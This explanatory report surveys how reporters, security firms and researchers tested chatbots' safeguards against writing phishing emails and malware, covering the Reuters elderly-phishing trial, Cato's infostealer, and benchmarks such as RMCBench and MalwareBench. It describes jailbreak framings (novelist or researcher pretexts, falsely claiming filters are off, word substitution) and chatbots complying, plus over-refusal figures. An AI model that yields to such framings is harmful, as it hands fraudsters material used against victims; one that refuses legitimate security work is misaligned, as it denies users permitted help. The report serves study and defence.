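# Red-teaming consumer chatbots for phishing emails and malware: what the tests show and how defenders use them

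## Chatbots, their safeguards and how testers score them

A chatbot is a product that lets the public talk to a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The best-known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Meta AI. They write letters and computer programs on request, and criminals can use the same skills to produce phishing emails and malware. Developers forbid such uses and build safeguards, meaning everything they do to stop harmful answers, from training the model to banning accounts. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, reporters, security firms, academics, government institutes and the developers themselves have tested those safeguards by asking chatbots for fraudulent messages and malicious code and recording the responses.

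Phishing means sending messages that trick people into clicking a link, paying money or revealing information. A common example is an email asking for a small fee to deliver a parcel. Spear phishing is phishing that uses facts about one person to target them. The parcel email might name the hiking boots the recipient ordered last week. Malware is software written to harm a computer or its user, such as a free screensaver that secretly copies the passwords saved in a browser. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find and fix its weaknesses, as when a museum pays someone to try to walk out with a painting.

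A jailbreak is a way of wording or framing a request that gets past a model's safeguards. For example, a homework chatbot might be trained never to give away answers. If a pupil gets the answers by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads them aloud, the pupil has found a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks work once, for one request. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls a jailbreak universal when it is reusable and succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

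### From the request to the answer

When a user asks a chatbot for an email in which a bank tells its customers to confirm their passwords, filters generally check the request before it reaches the model. If the request passes, the model, trained to be helpful and to avoid doing harm, writes an answer. A second set of filters checks that answer before the user sees it. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, described this process in Reuters' September 2025 investigation *We set out to craft a phishing scam*.

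The filters are usually classifiers, models used only to sort text into categories such as "probable fraud" and "harmless". Anthropic builds its classifiers from versions of Claude and runs several at once, each to detect one kind of harm, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). When a classifier detects a possible attempt to make spam or malware, Anthropic can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text that a chatbot's operator places ahead of the user's words. It stops the reply altogether only in a narrow set of cases. A steered reply may look like an ordinary one to a tester, which makes it hard to tell which safeguard shaped the reply.

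Refusal training changes the model itself. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word across a large body of internet text, which leaves it about as ready to continue a scam email as a recipe. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) outlines a second stage, in which human raters judge the model's answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) towards the answers the raters prefer. If raters consistently prefer a polite refusal to a finished scam email, refusals become more likely for requests that resemble the ones in training. The model acquires a tendency to refuse such requests rather than an explicit rule. In the Reuters investigation, Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI compared the process to training a dog. Chatbots also normally pick their words partly at random, and Reuters' reporters found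 that the same request could fail in one session and succeed in the next.

OpenAI changed the aim of this training with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models learned either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether the request looked permissible. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes that approach as brittle when users hide their intent, and poorly suited to subjects like cybersecurity, where a general answer is safe but a detailed one may not be. The new method, safe-completions, trains the model to give the most helpful answer whose content stays within policy, regardless of the user's apparent intent. This seems to suit malware better than phishing. A model can explain how ransomware spreads without providing working code, but a persuasive email with a link in it is already ready to use. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) notes that only the intention separates a good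 phishing email from a marketing email. A filter or model that sees only the text of a well-disguised request therefore has very little evidence of that intention.

Some developers also rely on the system prompt. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) mentions one that adds protections on top of the model's safety training. A developer can rewrite a system prompt quickly, but OpenAI noted in the GPT-5 card that such prompts change a model's output less than further training does. That comment was about flattery of users rather than phishing or malware.

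Willner called the built-in defences against fraud "deeply imperfect" because they reject legitimate requests and answer illegitimate ones. He partly blamed competition, since a company that blocks too much loses users.

The last layer works on accounts, often after the user already has the answer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post mainly about threats of violence, says that automated systems flag accounts or conversations and trained staff review the flagged material in context. If they find a serious breach, OpenAI closes the account and may ban the person's other accounts, though users can appeal. Anthropic also summarizes individual interactions and looks for patterns that no single message would reveal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model, to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged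 as potentially high risk.

This affects how to interpret almost every test that follows. A reporter who obtains one phishing email has shown that the filters and the model let it through, but not whether the account would have stayed open after a thousand such requests, which is closer to what a criminal operation needs. A tester whose account has attracted suspicion may also get stricter responses than a new user would.

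### The app, the developer interface and downloadable weights

The same model has different safeguards depending on how people access it. The consumer app, which is the website or phone program, has the company's system prompt, filters and account checks. It may also use more than one model. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT routed each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, so a person using the app could have been testing either. On OpenAI's tests with known jailbreaks for non-violent crime, the reasoning model avoided unsafe output 99.5% of the time and the fast model 93.4%.

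An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests directly to a model. Large tests mostly use one because pasting thousands of prompts into a web page is impractical. Developers who build on the API write their own instructions for the model, and OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5 card that these could get round its guardrails if the model handled them badly. It trains its models to give OpenAI's system messages priority over the developer's, and the developer's priority over the user's. Other protections are up to the developer. On its help page *API Safeguards Tools*, Anthropic lets developers choose whether to pass on user identifiers that would help it trace violations, and suggests that they add safety filters and suspend repeat offenders.

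Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's consumer app, improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. A tester who sends requests through the API without those instructions will therefore probably record more failures than a claude.ai user would meet. Safeguards also differ between Fable and Mythos, which have identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone with extra blocks on risky biology and cybersecurity tasks, and relaxes some of those blocks in Mythos for vetted customers, so a malware test on one would be poor evidence about the other.

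Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, then run and alter it. The download doesn't include the filters and account checks that run on the company's servers. It does include the model's trained refusals, but users can weaken those refusals with further training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, runs a consumer chatbot and also publishes model weights, so a finding about "DeepSeek" is hard to interpret unless the tester says which of the two they used.

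A test result applies only to the product tested, the route used to reach it and the month of the test. The month also matters because companies change their chatbots. While researchers were preparing *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, an approach that had at first got ChatGPT to write phishing emails stopped working after an update. ChatGPT then refused even when they explained that they were researchers. Google retrained Gemini after Reuters contacted the company.

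### The scores

The simplest score is the refusal rate, the share of test requests that a model declines. The compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that it answers as asked. The two often don't add up to 100%, because some replies neither refuse nor comply. If a model declines 150 of 200 harmful requests, fully answers 30 and gives vague or useless replies to the other 20, its refusal rate is 75% and its compliance rate is 15%. Safe-completion training deliberately makes such in-between replies more common, since a model trained that way will often give a harmless partial answer where an older one would have refused. OpenAI therefore scores GPT-5 on whether its output was "not unsafe", which includes both refusals and harmless answers.

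A refusal rate should also be read alongside an over-refusal rate, because a chatbot that declined everything would score 100%. Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a security trainer's request for help explaining phishing to new staff. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gives both figures for a Claude model from late 2025. The model scored 99.78% on plainly harmful requests and refused 0.23% of harmless ones on sensitive topics, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The unnecessary refusals clustered in areas that included cybersecurity.

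The attack success rate is the share of attempts, usually with a jailbreak, that yield harmful output as the study defines it. The rate depends heavily on that definition, since one study may count any reply that doesn't open with an apology and another only code that runs. Most tests are too large for people to mark, so a language model, called a judge model, usually scores the replies, and its errors affect the reported rate. Anthropic has people check a share of its automated grades for this reason.

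An attack success rate also depends on what testers count as an attempt. If a model refuses a given request 95% of the time and each new session is independent, someone who asks 20 times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real sessions are unlikely to be fully independent, but a model with a low attack success rate per attempt can still have a high one per persistent attacker.

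Any of these percentages comes from a limited number of trials, and a 95% confidence interval is the usual way to express how far chance could have moved it. The interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the study, would produce a range containing the true rate about 95% of the time. For a share *p* measured on *n* independent trials, the textbook approximation is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

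In the Reuters investigation, about 12 of 108 volunteers (about 11%) clicked on a link in a simulated phishing email. The margin of error is plus or minus 6 points, so the result is compatible with a click rate of about 5% to 17%. With 1,000 volunteers, the margin would shrink to about 2 points.

The formula is unreliable for refusal rates near 0% or 100%. A model that refuses 100 requests out of 100, for example, gets an interval of zero width. A better rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*, here 3%, since a model with a higher failure rate would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of refusing all 100 requests. Readers can't calculate a margin of error for some published figures because the number of requests is missing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against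 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't give the number of requests. A gap that large is unlikely to be noise on a test set of any reasonable size, but a gap of two or three points could be.

The 5% to 17% interval doesn't account for bias in how Reuters chose the emails. It sent its volunteers the nine of several dozen that looked most likely to work. A set of test requests can also be unrepresentative. GPT-5 did well on OpenAI's collection of known jailbreaks, but within weeks Reuters had little trouble getting it to write phishing emails with requests in ordinary English.

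### The starting point in 2023

The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in March 2023, was the first detailed account of this kind of testing for a leading chatbot model. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts from many fields test versions of GPT-4 before release. They found the model useful for some parts of social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access), including drafting phishing emails, and one of them used it to write targeted emails to a company's employees. But the model struggled to list targets or include recent facts in a message, and it wrote realistic material only when the tester supplied the background. It could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but did poorly at building attacks that exploited them. The experts concluded that GPT-4 was "not a ready-made upgrade" to existing social engineering methods. OpenAI said it had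 trained its models to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests and had expanded its monitoring.

The experts examined what the model could do for an attacker, partly using early versions with few safeguards, whereas the refusal training affected what the public version would agree to do. A chatbot can agree to write a phishing email and still give a criminal nothing new, if the email is no better than a template that has circulated for years. It can also refuse nearly everything while the underlying model would be a real help to anyone who got past the refusals. Counting refusals measures how often a chatbot will produce the material. It does not measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the tools they already had. Measuring uplift requires separate evidence, from sending the emails to people, running the code, or studying what criminals actually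 did.

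## Demonstrations by reporters and security firms

In a demonstration, the simplest test of a chatbot's safeguards, someone gets the chatbot to produce a phishing email or malware and publishes an account of it. Check Point, an Israeli security company, published one about three weeks after ChatGPT's release. In *OpwnAI*, Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen (2022) used ChatGPT to assemble a complete attack. It began with an email in the name of an invented web-hosting company, with an Excel file attached. A macro (a small program inside the spreadsheet) downloaded a reverse shell, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. Check Point Research's press release, *ChatGPT Produces Malicious Emails and Code* (2022), adds that the researchers had ChatGPT refine the email and also used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a notice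 warned them that the email might break OpenAI's content policy, but ChatGPT wrote it anyway. OpenAI has since updated the model to prevent such abuse, according to Techzine's *Researchers use ChatGPT to generate malware and phishing mails*.

One phishing email is enough to show that a chatbot can write them, but it is very weak evidence of how often the chatbot fails, because demonstrations usually don't report the number of attempts. A published success may have taken two requests or two hundred. Published demonstrations are also a biased sample of all attempts, since a firm that spent a week failing to get malware out of a chatbot would be unlikely to issue a press release about it. They are equally weak evidence of which chatbot is safer, since the tester may have tried harder with one than with another, or just had better luck. They also don't show whether criminals do the same thing,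 a question that Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) took up a few weeks later.

The British consumer group Which? ran a similar test on two early chatbots, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini). ChatGPT refused to write a phishing email in PayPal's name, and refused again when the testers left out the word "phishing". It complied when they asked for an ordinary email and described what it should say. In a survey of 1,235 members, Which? had found that 54% looked for poor grammar and spelling to spot a scam. This suggests that even a mediocre chatbot could help fraudsters by removing those errors, at least if they write poor English themselves.

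### The Reuters and Harvard investigation

Reuters published a much fuller demonstration in September 2025. Its reporters asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI) for emails that would defraud older Americans. Grok wrote one for a fake charity, warned the reporter not to use it in the real world, and offered, without being asked, to make it more urgent. The other five mostly refused when the request was clearly for a scam.

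All five chatbots dropped those refusals after mild coaxing, or once a reporter claimed to be a researcher studying phishing or a novelist writing about a scam operation. ChatGPT, then running the newly released GPT-5, first replied that deceiving seniors could do real harm. When the tester politely asked again, it wrote three emails seeking donations for a fictional non-profit. ChatGPT described them as ethical fundraising, but they were phishing emails because the charity did not exist.

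Disguise mattered less when the message itself was obviously fraudulent. Reuters asked for fake demands from the US tax authority and fake alerts from large banks. ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek refused at first, then wrote them when told they were for research. The same four gave detailed advice on running an entire fraud campaign, and DeepSeek included a way to delay victims' discovery of the fraud. Gemini advised on the best time of day to email retired people. Kathy Stokes, who runs a fraud-prevention network for AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, said the timing seemed to match what victims report. Hers was one of the few outside assessments of whether the chatbots' help was any good.

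Chatbots sometimes refused a request in one session and fulfilled it in another. Grok refused to write an email persuading seniors to hand over their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later. ChatGPT and Meta AI did the same with a version of the request that mentioned a novel, while Claude and Gemini consistently refused that version. But Gemini turned down one journalist who claimed to be a phishing researcher and, on the same day, helped the journalist's colleague with a similar request.

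A reporter who had tried Grok only once could therefore have reported either of two opposite results. The refusals by Claude and Gemini call for the same caution. Reuters doesn't say how many there were, and a chatbot that complied one time in ten would still refuse four times in a row about two-thirds of the time.

In one exchange, Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies phishing and worked with Reuters, asked DeepSeek for a scam email and falsely told it that its safety filters were off. The reasoning text that DeepSeek displays to users began by ruling out a phishing email, went back and forth, and ended with the conclusion that an instruction not to refuse had to be obeyed. If that text reflects what drove the answer, which isn't certain, the safeguard failed because the model treated a user's instruction as overriding its developer's rules.

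Reuters reported a change by only one company, Google, which said it had retrained Gemini and added safeguards against answers that broke its policies. Google declined to describe the safeguards, and Reuters reported no repeat of the test, so outsiders can't tell whether the changes made Gemini harder to persuade in general or only made it refuse the specific requests Reuters had used. Meta called the problem industry-wide. Anthropic said phishing breaks its usage policy and that it may suspend offenders. OpenAI declined to comment on the results, and neither xAI nor DeepSeek responded.

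### The trial with 108 volunteers

Reuters and Heiding then tested whether the emails would fool anyone. The reporters picked the nine emails they found most persuasive, which came from five of the chatbots. They left Gemini out because there were too few volunteers to test a sixth chatbot. The 108 volunteers came from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. They had agreed to take part in a behavioural study on emails, and a Harvard ethics committee had approved the study.

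Each volunteer received one to three emails with unique links, so the researchers could record who clicked. The links led to a page that explained the study and asked some questions. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes the 12 people who clicked as "compromised". That is a strong word, since nobody lost money or entered bank details, and a fraud can still be stopped after a click. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician, clicked on an offer of discounts and couldn't explain why. He told Reuters that he had given his card details to a real scammer the previous Christmas, and that his bank had blocked the $200 charge.

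Reuters compared the 11% with a figure from Proofpoint, a security firm whose clients send simulated phishing emails to their own employees. In 2024, 5.8% of those emails succeeded. The comparison makes the chatbots look about twice as effective as they were, because 11% is a share of people and 5.8% is a share of emails. Heiding and Lermen got 12 clicks from 268 emails, a rate of 4.5% per email, slightly below Proofpoint's figure. That gap means little, because retired volunteers and office workers differ in too many ways. The trial also had no comparison group that received phishing emails written by people, so it shows that emails from public chatbots can get clicks from older people, but not that they work better than ordinary phishing. Larger experiments, covered later, made that comparison.

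The choice of emails probably raised the click rate, though a criminal gang would choose its best emails too. Heiding and Lermen think the volunteers may have been warier than usual, which would have lowered the rate, because they knew they were in a study of emails and received several within a few days.

The counts for each chatbot invite a ranking:

| Chatbot | Emails sent | Clicks | Clicks per email |
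|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| Grok | 83 | 3 | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude | 22 | 1 | 4.5% |

(The emails add up to 269, one more than the published total.) Reuters warns against reading these figures as a measure of each chatbot's ability to deceive. Chance alone could explain why a chatbot got no clicks. If every email had the same 4.5% chance of a click, a chatbot with 33 emails in the trial would get none about 22% of the time. The trial also used only nine different emails from five chatbots, so each chatbot contributed only a few. Meta AI's lead could come from the subject of its emails, such as the discount offer that Gan clicked on, as easily as from the quality of its writing.

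In a separate test of refusals, Heiding and Lermen sent 40 requests to each of six models through the developers' APIs and had another model judge the replies. Ten requests were openly malicious, ten claimed the authority of a research project, ten gave no sign of a criminal purpose, and ten falsely stated that the safeguards were off. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the least likely to help. The other four, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, each complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one group. With only ten requests in a group, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about 28 points, so small differences between models are not meaningful.

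GPT-5 did well in the refusal test, but in the news report a polite second request was enough to get its help. These findings are compatible because the reporters used the ChatGPT app and could keep talking after a refusal, while the refusal test used the API and gave the model one chance at each request.

### Cato Networks and the password stealer

Malware demonstrations have one advantage over phishing demonstrations because the tester can run the result. Cato Networks, which sells network security to businesses, announced in March 2025 that one of its researchers, Vitaly Simonovich, had got chatbots to write an infostealer that steals passwords saved in Google's Chrome browser. According to Cato Networks' *The Rise of the Zero-Knowledge Threat Actor* (2025), he had no experience writing malware. TechRadar's *Not even fairy tales are safe* lists the models as GPT-4o in ChatGPT, DeepSeek's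 R1 and V3, and Microsoft Copilot. Simonovich got past their safeguards with a fictional scenario in which writing malware was normal.

He gave the chatbots feedback on the code over many rounds, and they improved it. Tech Monitor reports that Cato tried the finished program on Chrome 133 and that it retrieved the stored passwords. Cato describes the setting only as a controlled test environment. It doesn't say in its announcement whether antivirus software would have stopped the program or how an attacker would get it onto a victim's computer. A working password stealer is a stronger result than malicious-looking code that nobody has run, but it is only one part of an attack.

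Cato's test doesn't show that a "zero-knowledge threat actor" could now attack businesses with off-the-shelf tools, as the company concluded. Simonovich had never written malware, but he studies threats for a living, so he knew what an infostealer has to do and could tell when the code was getting closer, which many real beginners couldn't do. In TechNewsWorld's *AI Chatbots Can Be Easy Prey for 'Zero-Knowledge' Hackers*, he said that he never asked for a particular change and that the model worked everything out itself. If so, much of the programming skill did come from the chatbot. To measure how much, Cato would have needed to test several novices, some with a chatbot and others with only a search engine.

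Outside experts disagreed about how easy it is to jailbreak a chatbot. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, a digital certificate company, told TechNewsWorld that jailbreaking was "not trivial" but within reach of persistent users. Chris Gray of the security firm Deepwatch thought that defences were often robust and that attackers would struggle to keep finding new prompts that worked. Kurt Seifried of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, pointed out that some of the weakness can't be removed without making chatbots useless. Most chatbots won't recommend a rock for smashing a windscreen, he said, but they will explain which gravel to keep off a driveway because it damages windscreens.

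OpenAI and Microsoft acknowledged receiving Cato's findings, and DeepSeek didn't reply. Cato also told Google, whose browser was the target, but Google declined to look at the code. According to Tech Monitor, Cato's report doesn't indicate whether any of the companies changed anything. Google had retrained Gemini in response to a news agency's questions about phishing, but in that case the faulty product was its own chatbot.

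Companies like Cato profit when businesses worry about attacks. In its March announcement, Cato invites readers to download a report and register for an event, and it ends by describing its product. The company later advertised its *2026 Cato CTRL Threat Report* (2026) by promising "5 AI Attack Patterns You Can't Ignore", among them fake passports from ChatGPT's image generator. Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, scored ChatGPT, Claude and the website-building tool Lovable on how well they resisted novice scammers. Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (2025) noted that the company's forecast for the year had flagged this threat. Commercial interest doesn't make the results false, and the password stealer did retrieve passwords. It is more likely to affect which tests a company runs, which results it publishes and how broadly it generalises from them. News organisations also gain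 from alarming results, though Reuters printed the limits of its study alongside the findings.

### The Cybernews one-minute tests

In November 2025 the technology news site Cybernews published tests of six models from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. The tests come closer to measurement than the other demonstrations by journalists because the testers gave every conversation the same one-minute limit, long enough for a few exchanges, and scored every answer. They recorded whether the model fully complied, partly complied or refused, according to TechRadar's *Can top AI tools be bullied into malicious work?*. The requests included hate speech, self-harm, drugs, hacking and fraud. To apply some pressure, the testers first asked each model to act as a supportive friend.

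BetaNews' *Researchers reveal which AI models make the best partners in crime* (2025) reported that GPT-4o gave the most harmful help with financial fraud, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o set out a complete call-centre scam, including what the caller should say. The Claude models resisted better but still gave some unsafe information. As in the Reuters tests, models often gave more detail when the user claimed to be studying the subject. According to Brandsit's *A surprising ranking of (insecure) AI models*, GPT-4o's responses in the hacking category included a finished phishing email with a subject line and a fake link. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to give attack instructions but would explain types of attack and how to defend against them.

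Cybernews's score for partial compliance doesn't separate harmless or mild answers from ones that would really help a criminal. The ChatGPT models often answered with a hedged or sociological explanation, which Cybernews counted as partial compliance. GPT-5's safe-completion training encourages harmless partial answers, so the score could penalise the model for working as designed. Some of the supposedly harmful content was also mild. GPT-4o's failures included an account of how criminals wash the ink off cheques and a list of common ways to read articles behind a paywall.

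The one-minute limit means the tests can show that a model fails with almost no effort from the user, but not whether a model that refuses would still refuse after an hour. Neither TechRadar nor BetaNews gives the number of requests in each category, and the order of the models changed with the subject: GPT-4o did worst on fraud and Gemini 2.5 Pro on hate speech. Brandsit nonetheless advised companies to make resistance to manipulation a criterion when choosing a chatbot, and treated the ranking as evidence of which developers had done the necessary work. The criterion is sensible, but the ranking is too weak a basis for choosing a product.

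For *These AI chatbots are happy to help you run a crypto scam*, the cryptocurrency news site Protos asked several chatbots for help with an invented scam. Claude refused all three requests, while DeepSeek and Perplexity agreed to all three after the testers claimed to be writing a novel. Gemini agreed to one. Grok objected briefly, then wrote a phishing email and the code to handle the money. Claude also did well in the Cybernews tests and on the life-savings request from Reuters. These tests are weak individually, but together they are better evidence because they agree, so Claude was probably harder to persuade than most of its rivals at the time. Reuters still got phishing emails from it, and one of them drew a click.

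### Newer tests of consumer chatbots

In a more recent audit, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN put the same 18 scenarios to ten chatbots in November and December 2025, using accounts in the name of 13-year-old boys planning violence. Eight of the ten were willing to help, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude actively discouraged the user in 76%. Because every chatbot faced the same scenarios, the differences between them are easier to interpret than those in the Reuters investigation. These results may not carry over to phishing, where the request often looks like ordinary office work.

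The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), a Canadian research centre, ran 420 multi-message attacks on consumer chatbots in English and French. The chatbots produced the harmful content in full in 145 of them (35%). The centre cautions that this average combines products that nearly always refuse with much weaker ones. It also tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude both as apps and through their APIs, to measure how much protection the app adds. The same comparison would be useful in phishing tests, because reporters have mostly used the apps and academics the APIs.

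Britain's AI Security Institute found that most models behaved safely in its fraud scenarios, though determined users could still exploit weaker safeguards or hide their intent over several messages. That sounds more reassuring than the Reuters report, partly because the institute assessed how models behaved across a set of scenarios, while the reporters kept trying until something worked.

The models have also changed since 2025. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from July 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack its testers ran, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000. The testers sought reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A reporter who wants a single persuasive email needs far less, so the result doesn't show that the 2025 phishing tests would fail today.

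## Refusal benchmarks for malicious code

A benchmark is a fixed set of requests that testers put to every model and score in the same way. Testers count refusals as well as successes and put the same effort into each model, which avoids two weaknesses of the demonstrations. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen sets of requests for malicious code that appeared between July 2023 and October 2025. The smallest has 100 requests, of which only about ten concern malware, and the largest has 12,662.

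Young and Moody left out benchmarks that test whether a model writes insecure code by accident, which is a separate problem. A model that refuses every request for ransomware could still build an online shop that leaks customers' card numbers.

### How testers build a benchmark

Testers first choose which kinds of malware to cover. Young and Moody merged the categories of the thirteen sets into a list of 22 and found the coverage uneven. Ransomware, spyware and programs that give an attacker remote control appear in at least seven sets. Only one set covers attacks on firmware (the software built into devices), and two cover attacks hidden in components that other programs rely on. A refusal rate from these sets therefore mostly measures how often chatbots refuse requests for familiar malware.

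Next, the testers write the requests. For *RMCBench*, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) started from real malware. They found 392 popular repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had ChatGPT-3.5 describe what the code did. Two of the researchers checked the descriptions and removed duplicates. For Meta's CyberSecEval, introduced in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), security engineers wrote fragments of sentences, such as a role for the user and an attack technique. The team combined the fragments into full requests and had a Llama model vary the wording. This produced 1,000 requests, 100 for each of ten categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

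How to interpret a refusal depends on the wording of the request. Bhatt and colleagues say they test openly malicious requests, but in some of their examples the user claims to be a security tester or asks for a "benign" version of an attack. Some developers would want their model to help with such requests, so a model that complies hasn't necessarily failed.

The testers then send every request to every model, usually through an API or on their own computers, without the filters and account checks of a consumer app. They also choose how many times to send each request. Chen and colleagues collected one answer per request from each of eleven models, for a total of 5,203 answers, while Meta collected three per request.

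A person or a program then scores the answers. Meta used a program to find typical refusal phrases, then had two of its own models judge whether the remaining answers would help an attacker. For RMCBench, ChatGPT-4 sorted the answers into refusals, harmful answers and unclear ones, such as gibberish or code for a different task. The sorting took less than ten hours and cost $152.80. Finally, testers divide the number of refusals or harmful answers by the total number of answers to get a rate, which they often average across all the models tested.

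### The results for RMCBench and MalwareBench

RMCBench tested 11 models dating from 2022 to 2024. Two were OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, and the other nine were small open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On average, the models refused 28.71% of the 473 requests. Meta's Llama-2-13B refused the most, at 48.84%, and ChatGPT-4 came sixth, at 35.73%.

That average combines two tasks. In 282 requests, Chen and colleagues described a malicious program in words and asked for the code, and the models refused 40.36% of them. In the other 191, they supplied malicious code and asked the model to fill in a missing part or translate the code into another programming language, and the models refused only 11.52%. If the test had included only the first kind of request, the same models' average refusal rate would have been 40% instead of 29%.

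The 11.52% is less alarming than it sounds because a user who can paste in the malware already has most of it. The missing part averaged 3.8 lines, and Chen and colleagues counted any completion as harmful, even if the added lines were harmless by themselves. The result still suggests that refusals at the time depended heavily on a request's wording and much less on what the attached code did.

Wording also mattered in requests with no code attached. The models refused 60.80% of requests that contained a giveaway term such as "flood attack", but only 28.43% of those that described the program's function without one. The two sets of requests mostly describe different programs, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

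Chen and colleagues also combined requests from the second group with jailbreak templates from a public website. With the templates, ChatGPT-3.5, their main target, refused 4% of these requests, down from about 23%, but ChatGPT-4 refused 56%, up from 35%. OpenAI may have trained ChatGPT-4 to recognise the templates, which had been public for some time, or the templates may have made ordinary-looking requests seem suspicious.

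*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested jailbreaks more thoroughly with a benchmark called MalwareBench. The researchers wrote 320 requests by hand and applied eleven published jailbreak methods to each, producing 3,520 disguised versions. They tested 29 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-preview from 2024, DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, and several older coding models. According to the paper's abstract, the models rejected 60.93% of the plain requests and 39.92% of the disguised ones.

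The paper's tables show an average refusal rate of 61.12% for plain requests, across only twelve of the 29 models, and 49.65% for disguised requests, across all 29. For the twelve models with both results, the rate falls from 61% to about 53%, a drop of 8 points rather than the 21 implied by the abstract.

Individual models also moved in opposite directions:

| Model | Refused, plain requests | Refused, with jailbreaks |
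|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 70% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 25% | 40% |

As with ChatGPT-4 in RMCBench, some jailbreaks seem to have made o1-preview and Llama 3.3 more likely to refuse. An average over eleven methods therefore understates the risk from a criminal who tries several and keeps the one that works. The most effective method replaced suspicious words with harmless ones, and the models refused only 32% of those requests. This is consistent with RMCBench's result for requests without giveaway terms, and with Reuters getting phishing emails using ordinary English.

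Refusal rates can be misleading. CodeGen-Multi, a model with only 350 million parameters, had a 66% refusal rate on the plain requests, well above DeepSeek-R1's. Li and colleagues observed that such small models often reply with irrelevant text because they can't follow the instruction, so some of CodeGen-Multi's apparent refusals were probably failures to understand the request. Such failures would still make the model useless for writing malware, but they don't reflect any safeguard.

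### Meta's compliance test

Meta reports the compliance rate, the share of requests that get a helpful answer, instead of the refusal rate. Bhatt and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families in 2023. The average compliance rate is 53% in the paper's summary and 52% in its results. The models refused most often when asked to help run an attacker's code or hide on a hacked computer. They helped more often with ambiguous requests, such as finding the machines on a network, which administrators also do.

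The Code Llama models, which Meta had trained further on programming, complied more often than the ordinary Llama 2 models. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that Code Llama may have had less safety training or may simply have been better at code. The second explanation is possible because an answer had to be useful to count as compliance, so a model that tried to help but produced nonsense would have looked safe.

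Meta repeated the test on Llama 3 in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). It found that Llama 3 refused about as often as comparable models and still complied with many requests, but adding Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model, reduced the risk substantially. Meta had an interest in these results because it wrote the test and made the model, but outsiders can repeat the work using the requests and code it has published.

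None of these scores is a good measure of whether the answer was correct. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) introduces 100 requests for small, specific tasks that an attacker might need done in the course of a day, and measures both how often the models complied and how accurate their answers were. This comes closer to measuring uplift, because a wrong answer doesn't help an attacker. Measuring accuracy also requires more detailed requests. Shorter versions didn't specify the platform, so the researchers couldn't judge whether an answer would work.

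### How well judge models match people

For RMCBench, Chen and colleagues labelled 269 answers themselves and compared their labels with ChatGPT-4's. They report a weighted accuracy of 96.2%. Their table shows 237 matching labels, an unweighted accuracy of 88%.

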